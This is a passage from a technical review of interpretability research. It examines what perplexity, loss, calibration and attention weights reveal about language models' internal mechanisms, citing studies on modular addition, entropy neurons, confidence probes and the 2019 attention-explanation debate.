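Fixing the left side gives an iso-perplexity curve, which contains all the combinations of confidence and accuracy that have the same perplexity. For example, a model that is right half the time with 60 percent confidence has a log-perplexity of 0.714. A model with 90 percent confidence must be right about 72 percent of the time to match it. If it is right only 70 percent of the time, its perplexity is worse than the first model's, even though it is more accurate. Higher confidence can also make up for lower accuracy. If a model is right 90 percent of the time with 60 percent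 confidence, a model with 80 percent confidence can match its perplexity by being right about 76 percent of the time.

The curves show that such misrankings can happen, but not how often, because a real model's confidence varies from one prediction to the next. Veličković and colleagues therefore trained a transformer on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. They trained it on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 across checkpoints, close to the −1 of a perfect inverse relationship. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities.

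This result comes from one training set-up on a task that is difficult for transformers at new lengths, so it doesn't show how often language models in general fail this way. Perplexity was a good guide to accuracy on familiar inputs, but those are the inputs on which a general rule would be hardest to tell apart from a shortcut that works only on short strings.

It is also debatable whether this is a flaw in perplexity. Perplexity measures the quality of a model's probabilities, and an overconfident model's probabilities are worse. Accuracy is the better measure of how often the model's first choice is right.

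### Errors that disappear in a long average

Veličković and colleagues also prove that a model can fail at a task while its log-perplexity approaches zero. In their task, the model receives a string of bits and a stop symbol, and must copy the string. They assume a transformer that reads from left to right, has bounded position encodings (most common types qualify), and always outputs its most probable bit. They also assume that the model can correctly copy the opening bits of some infinite string, however many it is given, and that it gives each correct bit a probability above one half by at least some fixed margin.

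The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues. For these transformers, two inputs of equal length that end in the same symbol produce nearly the same output probabilities if they differ in a small enough fraction of positions. If someone flips one bit in a sufficiently long input, the model therefore still outputs the original string, which is now wrong in one place. That error adds a limited amount to the total loss, so it affects the average less as the string gets longer. If the model gives the flipped bit a probability of 0.001, the error adds 6.9 nats to the total, which raises the average by 0.43 over 16 bits but only 0.007 over 1,000 bits.

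The log-perplexity of the failed copy approaches zero only if the model copies the original string with complete certainty. If the model is less certain, the value approaches the log-perplexity of the correct copy. The theorem proves that such inputs exist but not that they are common. Because the failed copy has only one wrong bit, the result matters mainly for tasks where a single error makes the answer useless. In experiments with a small copying model and with Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model, Veličković and colleagues compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the two log-perplexities converged while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

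The theorem concerns two inputs to one model, but the same arithmetic applies to two models. On a long string of zeros with a single 1, a network that copies its input would have almost the same perplexity as one that always outputs zeros, although the second has no copying mechanism.

Fang and colleagues argued in 2025 that, in long documents, averaging over thousands of tokens can hide the few that depend on distant context, just as a loss curve can hide a new mechanism that helps with only a few tokens. They propose LongPPL, a variant that averages over far fewer tokens. Veličković and colleagues agree that it should avoid much of the dilution, but argue that the effect of confidence would remain. They also cite Gelberg and colleagues (2025), who found that models kept a low perplexity even when they could not reach the relevant information at all. Low perplexity on long documents is therefore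 weak evidence that a model has a mechanism for using distant context.

Perplexity has a related weakness on model-generated text, where repetitive text can score well because each repetition is easy to predict. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, changed models' activations to make the models write about a chosen concept, then used a separate language model to calculate the perplexity of the results. The number of different words divided by the total number of words agreed more closely with a large language model's fluency ratings than perplexity did. The researchers had checked those ratings against their own.

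### Equal loss with different representations

The models compared so far differed in accuracy as well as confidence. A stricter test is to compare models that give nearly the same probabilities. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) did this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They trained models to fill in masked tokens in artificial text whose true probabilities they could calculate, so they knew the lowest loss any model could reach. For text generated from a random grammar, that minimum is 3.196 nats. A model close to the minimum must give nearly correct probabilities, so models that all get close to it differ mostly in how they compute those probabilities.

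Liu and colleagues then trained a linear probe on each model's activations to identify hidden grammatical categories in the sentences. They compared a normally trained transformer with one trained to keep the same loss while making its activations less useful for such tasks. They also included an imaginary "lookup table", a model whose internal representation is the list of correct probabilities.

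| Model | Loss | Probe accuracy, task A | Probe accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The two trained losses differ by 0.002, which is a sizable gap when both are within 0.010 of the minimum. But this gap can't explain the whole pattern, since the lookup table has the best loss and the worst probe accuracy. The results show that models can predict almost equally well while a linear probe can recover different information from their activations.

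The adversarial model shows only that someone can build such a case on purpose, but two other comparisons used ordinary training. Models kept improving on the probe tasks after their loss had stopped falling, and larger models did better than smaller ones at almost the same loss, by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three kinds of artificial text. Real language is too complex for current models to get this close to the minimum loss, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

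The same work includes a toy problem that two different mechanisms solve with zero loss. Each sentence contains equal numbers of left and right brackets, and the model must fill in one missing bracket. One solution uses two units to count the brackets and supplies whichever kind is one short. The other combines many random features that happen to give the right answer for every valid sentence. On random strings, where the numbers of left and right brackets may differ by any amount, the counting features still measure the imbalance, but the random features may not help. Liu and colleagues constructed both solutions by hand and proved their properties, so the example shows that loss can't distinguish them, but not that training would produce both.

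### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59 and examined how they computed the answers. They concluded that networks with perfect accuracy could use two different algorithms.

Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. The Clock algorithm is the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues described in their grokking network, and it requires multiplying the coordinates of the two inputs. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is near. This needs only absolute values, which the units in an MLP can easily compute. For a circle with frequency w, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these logits:

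Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For the correct answer the second cosine is 1, so the Clock logit is always 1, while the Pizza logit depends on the distance between the inputs. With w = 2π/59, the inputs 10 and 20 give a Pizza logit of 0.86. The inputs 0 and 30 have the same sum but lie almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre and the logit is only 0.03. A network can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, compared with 91.4 percent with three circles.

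The researchers told the networks apart by measuring how much the correct logit depends on the difference a − b. On their scale, 0 means the difference determines the logit and 1 means it has no influence. The typical Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. The Pizza network gave equal weight to all positions in its attention layer, while the Clock network had normal attention. As they moved gradually from one design to the other, the algorithm that networks usually learned changed abruptly.

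Zhong and colleagues selected networks with 100 percent accuracy, not equal loss. Their comparison shows that networks with perfect accuracy can use different algorithms, but it only indirectly supports the same conclusion about networks with equal loss.

A later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), disputes that these networks learn two different algorithms. The researchers downloaded trained Clock and Pizza networks from the original project, examined the inputs to their MLP units, and grouped the units by frequency to study each group as a whole. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation within a group. The points filled a disc, as expected under the Pizza algorithm, instead of lying only on its edge, as expected under the Clock algorithm. The researchers conclude that a true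 Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in these networks. This conclusion also casts doubt on part of the earlier account of the grokking network.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a common procedure, at a more abstract level. In both types of network, each group of units narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups identify a single number. The procedure resembles using the Chinese remainder theorem to identify a number from its remainders after several divisions.

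The shared disc is good evidence that the original contrast was too sharp, especially because it comes from the same trained networks. But the measured difference in how the final logits depend on a − b remains. Whether the two networks "work differently" depends on the level of description, so anyone claiming that they do or don't should say which level they mean.

The newer work also covers networks that receive the two numbers side by side, without first adding their vectors. In these networks, the points needed four dimensions and formed a torus, the surface of a ring. A torus keeps the positions of a and b separate, while the disc keeps only the sum of their vectors. So even on the critics' account, networks that learn the same task can represent its inputs in different ways.

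### Measuring the loss around a model

A loss value describes one setting of the parameters, so researchers can learn more by measuring how the loss changes nearby. Liu and colleagues used the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in all parameter directions. On a third grammatical task, the normal and adversarial models both had a loss of 3.20, but the normal model's trace was 8.0 and the adversarial model's was 19.3. The normal model, which was flatter, also had the higher probe accuracy (55.7 percent against 50.2). Liu and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, the random variation between training batches pushes a model towards flatter solutions after its loss has reached the minimum, which would explain why the probe results continued to improve.

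The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures a different feature of the same surroundings. It records how quickly the region of low loss shrinks as the threshold for "low" becomes stricter. Two losses with a single parameter w show the idea:

L = w² and L = w⁴

The losses w² and w⁴ both reach their minimum of 0 at w = 0, so the loss there can't distinguish them. For a small threshold ε, the region where L < ε has width 2ε^(1/2) for w² and 2ε^(1/4) for w⁴. With ε = 0.0001, the widths are 0.02 and 0.2. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the exponent of ε, so it is 1/2 for the first loss and 1/4 for the second. A lower LLC means more of the nearby settings work almost equally well.

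With d parameters that each contribute a squared term, the volume of the region is proportional to ε^(d/2), and the LLC is d/2. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC. The LLC therefore roughly measures how many parameters the solution depends on. Steepness alone doesn't change it. The losses w² and 100w² both have an LLC of 1/2, because the volume of the region is proportional to ε^(1/2) in each case.

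In a large network nobody can calculate the volume directly, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling parameter settings near the trained ones. Barez and colleagues report that Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked these estimates as transformers trained and found that changes in them coincided with identifiable stages in the formation of internal structure. Other researchers estimated a separate LLC for each attention head in a two-layer transformer and found that heads of the same type had similar curves over training. Without specifying in advance which types of head to look for, they also found a previously unknown circuit for common sequences of tokens that need not be adjacent.

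The LLC is more informative than the loss, but two different mechanisms can have the same LLC, and a change in the LLC does not identify the mechanism behind it. The evidence so far comes from transitions that had already happened, and Barez and colleagues say that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict one. Estimates for individual heads also take a lot of compute and come only from toy models.

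A third method compares two trained models directly. The researcher moves in a straight line from one set of parameters to the other and measures the loss on the way:

θ(t) = (1 − t) × θ₁ + t × θ₂, for t from 0 to 1

If the loss rises in the middle, a barrier separates the models. Lubana and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that such a barrier indicates different mechanisms, after allowing for trivial rearrangements of units like the swap described above. Barez and colleagues add that two models without a barrier between them may still use different mechanisms.

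### Does loss still predict what models can do?

Loss is still a good guide to ability. Across ordinary language models, a lower loss usually goes with better performance on other tasks, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and developers rely on this when they compare designs. Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that loss predicts abilities across model sizes, so knowing a model's size would add little once its loss is known.

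Liu and colleagues cite two exceptions outside artificial text. Tay and colleagues found that narrow, deep transformers outperformed wide, shallow ones with the same loss, and Xie and colleagues found that larger models were better at in-context learning than smaller ones with similar perplexity. These findings are compatible with a strong overall correlation, because loss can explain most of the differences in ability across a group that ranges from very poor to very good predictors, even if other factors must explain the differences between models with nearly the same loss.

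Individual abilities are also harder to forecast than the loss. Barez and colleagues describe an alternative by Snell and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned small models on the target task and observed how much earlier the ability appeared. That shift let them predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

In the preprint *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) argues that two models with identical loss can be on opposite sides of a transition in how two abilities interact. The preprint compares benchmark scores across eight Pythia models, a public family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Loss follows a smooth curve as the models grow. But scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, have a correlation of −0.989.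 Amin places the transition at about 3.5 billion parameters and argues that the two abilities compete below that size and support each other above it.

The study can't establish that last claim because it contains no pair of models matched on loss. The correlation is also less striking than it looks, because any two scores will correlate strongly if one rises steadily with size and the other falls, and earlier work had found that truthfulness scores can fall before they recover in larger models. The 95 percent interval for the critical size runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, which extends beyond the largest model in the family.

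Amin suggests that the conflict arises because narrow models have too little room at their output. As evidence, Amin divides both scores by model width, which changes the correlation to +0.963. But even if neither score changed with width, dividing both by it would make them correlate perfectly, and Amin acknowledges that this step can create a spurious correlation. In a separate test of the output layer, a wider output projection restored agreement between the two abilities in one Pythia model. Until another group replicates that test and compares models of equal loss, the hidden transition remains a hypothesis.

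## What does calibration reveal about how a model represents its own uncertainty?

Researchers calculate calibration from a model's outputs alone, and they can improve the score without changing anything inside the model. The score therefore can't show by itself how the model represents uncertainty internally. Calibration seems relevant to that question because it compares confidence with accuracy, whereas perplexity mixes the two.

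### Expected calibration error

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a model gives ten answers with a confidence of 0.8 and ten with a confidence of 0.6, and six answers in each group are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 for the first group and 0 for the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1. If the model had given all twenty answers a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would be a perfect 0, even though nobody could use that confidence to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

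Telling right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination, and the usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The model that always gives 0.6 scores 0.5. A model can also discriminate perfectly but be poorly calibrated. If it gives its twelve right answers a confidence of 0.9 and its eight wrong answers 0.8, its AUROC is 1 but its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38.

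The standard fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. Researchers choose the T that gives the lowest ECE on a separate set of questions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-4o on multiple-choice factual questions in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. The best T was 4.1, which gave an ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90. Because the division happens after the model has computed its logits, the improvement in ECE doesn't reflect a change in the model. Temperature scaling is guaranteed to leave AUROC unchanged only when each question has two options. With four, a new temperature can change which of two questions has the higher confidence, although Kumaran and colleagues treat AUROC as unaffected.

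### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers use "confidence" for several quantities. One is token probability, the probability the model gives to the answer it produces. Another is verbal confidence, a number or phrase such as "almost certain" that the model writes when asked how sure it is. A third is confidence over meanings, the total probability of all answers that mean the same thing. If a model gives "FBI" a probability of 0.4, "Federal Bureau of Investigation" 0.3 and "CIA" 0.3, its confidence that the answer is the FBI is 0.7.

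Researchers often estimate confidence over meanings by sampling several answers and counting how many agree. Sarfati and colleagues tested this with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events. They sampled ten answers to each of 296 questions at a range of temperatures and used another language model to judge which answers were equivalent. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to about 1.6, the share of answers in the largest group fell from 66 to 30 percent, while accuracy stayed near 37 percent and verbal confidence near 50 percent. Agreement between samples therefore depends heavily on temperature, which is set outside the model, and a calibration result for one kind of confidence may not hold for another.

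### Entropy neurons

The most specific proposed mechanism for regulating token probabilities is a small group of neurons in the last MLP, called entropy neurons or confidence neurons. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Stolfo and colleagues (2024) analysed these neurons, and Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) summarise and test the explanation in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

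Like any MLP unit, an entropy neuron adds a vector to the residual stream. Its vector points mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into logits, nearly ignores. Whatever direct effect remains is about the same for every token, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. But before the unembedding, layer normalisation (LayerNorm) rescales the residual stream:

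LN(x) = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's coordinates, and γ and β are learned parameters. The neuron's vector makes σ larger, so LayerNorm divides everything else in the stream by a larger number. All the logits shrink together and the probabilities become more even.

Suppose the centred vector x − μ has length 30, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 40 at right angles to it. The total length becomes 50, so after LayerNorm the part that determines the logits is 30/50, or 0.6, of its previous size. If three tokens had logits of 5, 2.5 and 0, they now have 3, 1.5 and 0. The leading token's probability falls from 0.92 to 0.79, but that token is still the most likely. The neuron has the same effect as a temperature of 1.67, except that the model can vary the effect from token to token.

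Researchers find such neurons by looking for large output weights whose effect varies little across the vocabulary. Baroni and colleagues then replaced the activations of the top three neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. Entropy fell by more than 3 percent, but the loss changed by only 0.1 percent, so a researcher who monitored only the loss could easily have missed the mechanism.

Removing LayerNorm gives a more direct test of the explanation. Baroni and colleagues replaced σ with a constant in GPT-2 Medium, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. The same three neurons still had large weights, and their effect on the logits still varied little across the vocabulary, but ablating them no longer changed the entropy or the loss. This is good evidence that the neurons work through the normalisation scale.

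How much these neurons contribute to calibration is less clear. Baroni and colleagues compared the original GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family, with the version without LayerNorm and a control that had the same amount of fine-tuning.

| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned, without LayerNorm | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.025 |

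Removing LayerNorm raised expected calibration error (ECE) by only 0.003 in this model, and Baroni and colleagues report that its entropy neurons behaved differently from those in smaller models. They report a larger rise, to 0.034, for GPT-2 Medium, but the starting value they print (0.0019) lies outside its own confidence interval (0.018 to 0.020). Removing LayerNorm affects every other component too, so even a large rise in ECE would not measure the contribution of a few neurons. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three neurons in the fine-tuned control made its entropy match that of the version without LayerNorm, but their losses still differed by about 0.06. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the disabled neurons explain only part of the overconfidence.

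Du, Li and colleagues (2025) infer in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that entropy neurons cannot explain why post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, changes a model's confidence. They compared base and post-trained versions of models from the Llama and Mistral families. In each version, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and selected the ten whose effect varied least across the vocabulary. The base and post-trained lists overlapped heavily, and the shared neurons had similar measurements before and after post-training.

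That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, which comes from weights alone. Entropy neurons could be more or less active after post-training even if their weights look the same, and in GPT-2 Medium they kept their characteristic weights even when they had stopped working. The comparison makes it unlikely that post-training replaces one set of entropy neurons with another. To rule out a change in how the model uses these neurons, researchers would need to compare their activations and ablate them in both versions of the model.

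### Does a model act on its confidence?

A model might carry information about its uncertainty without using it. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models use this information by letting them abstain. They asked GPT-4o 1,000 questions with four options each and recorded the probability of the chosen option. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to decline to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6 percent of the time, more often when its earlier confidence had been low. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77 percent.

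Earlier confidence predicted abstention much better than did the question's difficulty, its wording or the ease of finding relevant documents. But it left much unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 means no better than guessing from the overall abstention rate. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold. Adding the earlier confidence to a prediction based on the threshold alone raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24. GPT-4o also abstained more often than instructed. When its confidence was 80 percent, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46 percent.

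Kumaran and colleagues ran their causal test on Gemma 3 27B because they needed access to activations. Their method, activation steering, adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. To make the vector, they took questions that the model had answered correctly and calculated a margin for each, the probability of its best answer minus the probability of abstaining. They averaged the activations at the last prompt token over 25 questions with large margins, then subtracted the average over 25 with small margins. Across 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2 percent of the time without steering. Adding the vector at full strength reduced this to 7.0 percent, and subtracting it raised it to 66.5 percent.

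The vector clearly affects whether the model abstains, but it may not represent confidence in the answer. Its definition includes the probability of abstaining, so it could partly encode a tendency to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues address this with a statistical analysis that attributes 67 percent of the effect to a shift in probability from abstention to the real answers. However, Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstention had the highest probability. The probability shift is therefore nearly the same thing as the choice it is meant to explain.

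Verbal confidence provides evidence separate from the token probabilities. In a separate run, each of four models saw its own answer and rated its confidence in it on a ten-step scale. These ratings distinguished right from wrong answers less well than the token probabilities did, but they improved predictions of when the model would abstain in all four cases. The two measures were only moderately correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4).

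Kumaran and colleagues then trained linear probes on Gemma's activations at the last token before the answer. The probes explained 39 percent of the variance in verbal confidence and 58 percent of the variance in temperature-scaled token confidence. Adding the activations to token confidence explained a further 27 percent of the variance in verbal confidence, so the activations contain information about verbal confidence that token confidence lacks. But a probe for whether the answer was correct reached an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of token confidence. Activations can therefore carry much more information about how confident a model will be than about whether it is right. Because the probes did not alter the activations, they also can't show that abstention depends on all the information they decoded.

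### How a model produces a verbal rating

When asked how confident it is in an answer, a model might work out its confidence at that point or retrieve an assessment it made earlier. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating, ending in a colon. At the line break, the model has processed the answer but not the request, because attention reaches only earlier tokens. A confidence signal there that affects the rating would be evidence that the model assessed its answer before reading the request.

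Steering at the line break changed the rating most in layers 21 to 25, while steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. Replacing the answer's tokens with average values lowered the rating to the lowest class. Restoring only the line-break activation recovered part of the original rating, most at layer 25.

To test whether the line break stores only the answer, which the model could assess later, the researchers swapped activations there between questions. An activation from a low-confidence question lowered the confidence rating for a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating for the low-confidence question. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had less effect, so the line break carries information about confidence that transfers to an unrelated answer.

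The researchers also blocked attention between selected positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Preventing the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20 percent of ratings, with the strongest effect in layers 22 to 28. Preventing the colon from attending to the line break changed about 21 percent, mostly in layers 30 to 36. When they stopped the colon from attending to the question and answer, only about 10 percent changed, the same as in a control. The order of these layers suggests that information flows from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

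However, each of these blocks left most ratings unchanged, and in the longer original prompt, blocking the path from the line break to the colon had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information can travel through the many tokens in between. They describe retrieval as the main route but not the only one.

The stored signal also seems to contain more than token probability. At layer 40, a probe on the line-break activation explained 38 percent of the variance in verbal confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10 percent. The researchers report about 75 percent for the same position in a separate comparison, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Interventions at the last token before the answer did not change the confidence rating. Steering at the equivalent position had a large effect in the abstention experiments, but there the model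 had already seen the possible answers and was about to choose whether to answer or abstain.

### When a probe is better calibrated than the model

If a model's activations contain information about its confidence, a probe might give better calibrated estimates than the model's own statements. Sarfati and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire and at Eternis, trained probes to predict whether forecasts by an Eternis model would prove correct. On 3,020 test forecasts, their chosen probe and the model's verbal confidence were almost equally good at separating correct forecasts from incorrect ones, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But the probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for verbal confidence. When the model gave a confidence of 0.93, its forecasts were right only 70 percent of the time.

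This result doesn't establish that the model has a well-calibrated internal estimate and distorts it when it writes a number. The researchers trained the probe on forecasts labelled right or wrong, and that training could correct the probe's confidence even if the activations contained no such estimate. Calibration also depended on the type of probe, even though both types read the same model. Attention probes, which take a weighted average of activations across tokens, distinguished right forecasts from wrong ones about as well as covariance probes, which measure how activations vary together. But the attention probes were persistently overconfident, while the covariance probes were much better calibrated.

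A fairer comparison would also correct the verbal confidence using known outcomes. Sarfati and colleagues did this in a mathematics experiment with a version of Qwen3-8B trained to give calibrated confidence. The corrected verbal confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). But the probe discriminated best, with an AUROC of 0.929, followed by a measure based on the probabilities of all the tokens in the response, at 0.865. The higher AUROC is better evidence that the activations contain information missing from the other measures, because making every estimate more cautious doesn't improve discrimination.

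### Similar scores from different causes

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, measured calibration in eight model families on multiple-choice questions in many languages. Their results for LLaMA3 show that expected calibration error (ECE) can be misleading on its own.

| Language | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 0.046 | 0.804 |
| French | 51.3% | 0.139 | 0.714 |
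| Yoruba | 27.4% | 0.082 | 0.580 |
| Average outside English | 41.5% | 0.231 | 0.641 |

LLaMA3 had a lower ECE in Yoruba than in French, but its accuracy in Yoruba was close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. A model that guesses can be well calibrated if its confidence is also about 25 percent. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Outside English, LLaMA3 was underconfident and Aya, a multilingual model, was overconfident, but their average ECEs were similar, at 0.231 and 0.268.

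To find the source of poor calibration, Zhou and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to every layer and recorded the probability each gave to the model's final answer. In English, calibration improved with depth and was best at the last layer. In many other languages, it was best in late-intermediate layers, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3, then worsened. They propose that intermediate layers represent meaning in a form shared across languages, and that the last layers adapt it to mostly English output.

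The pattern fits this account but doesn't establish it. Confidence in the final answer changes from layer to layer, and ECE can fall just because average confidence passes close to the model's accuracy. With an accuracy of 41.5 percent, a layer that gave every answer a probability of 0.415 would have an ECE of 0, but its probabilities would contain no information about which answers were right. An AUROC peak at the same layers would be evidence of a better uncertainty signal, and patching could test whether the later layers degrade it.

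Calibration points to a mechanism when researchers change a component and confidence changes as the proposed mechanism predicts, as it did for the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium. The final probabilities alone could not have identified those neurons, because doubling the scale σ inside the model produces almost the same probabilities, and therefore almost the same ECE, as dividing the logits by 2 afterwards.

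## Do attention patterns show which information a model uses?

Only attention moves information between positions in a transformer, so attention weights describe an internal step that the model must take to use its context. They are also easy to read, because a researcher can display a head's weights as a heatmap over the text without training a probe.

Attention patterns have also led to discoveries. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by where they attend in repeated random sequences. Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT that attend between a verb and its object (such as "baked" and "cake") or between a pronoun and the person it refers to, according to Kadem and Zheng's *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). Patterns like these are good evidence that a head consistently attends to certain kinds of tokens. Whether the model bases its output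 on the tokens with high weights is a separate question, which three groups of researchers tested in 2019.

### The 2019 dispute

Most of the models in this dispute were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update a running state. They produced a hidden state h(t) for each word t, and a single attention layer averaged these states before the network classified the text:

prediction = σ(θ · Σ α(t) h(t))

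Here α(t) is the attention weight of word t, θ is a list of learned parameters, and σ turns the resulting score into a probability.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They trained networks to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On IMDB film reviews, attention had a correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with the effect of leaving each word out. On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, the correlation with gradients was about 0.1.

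They tested the second expectation by changing the attention weights in trained networks while keeping everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights among the words often had little effect on the output. For the classification tasks, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the network had attended strongly to "waste" in "what a waste of time". The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review was still 0.01. The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital notes. In the positive cases, a few words were strong evidence, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

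The formula helps to explain why such alternatives exist. The score inside σ is a weighted average of one number per word, θ · h(t). If these numbers are −5, −4 and −5 for three words, weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of −4.9, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so its weights can be rearranged in many ways without changing the output for that review. A recurrent network also spreads information between words before the attention layer, so many hidden states may contain the same information about the review's sentiment. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.65.

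Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim: that attention weights rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by importance to the model's decision, whatever those states contain. They removed states from trained text classifiers, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, and checked whether the decision changed. Removing the state with the highest weight usually affected the output probabilities more than removing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases the decision stayed the same.

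Serrano and Smith then removed states in ranked order until the decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. Ranking by attention often took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by gradients took fewer still. In each of the 16 networks that mixed information between words, gradients beat attention on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention beat gradients. In networks without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

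### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text and inserted them by hand, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on recurrent networks doing binary classification.

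"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) tests whether a task needs attention by training networks with equal weights on every word. This made almost no difference on two news tasks, so the paper leaves them out of its later experiments. It also compares eight networks trained from different random starting points to measure how much attention weights vary between training runs. The weights were stable on short film-review sentences (SST) but varied widely on negative diabetes cases, which makes it less surprising that alternative weights can give similar predictions for those cases.

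The third test transferred the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights identify important words, they should help this network too. The fourth test trained a complete network to make predictions similar to the original's while using different attention weights. The table reports the results as F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

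| Task | Recurrent network, learned attention | Recurrent network, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, original's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

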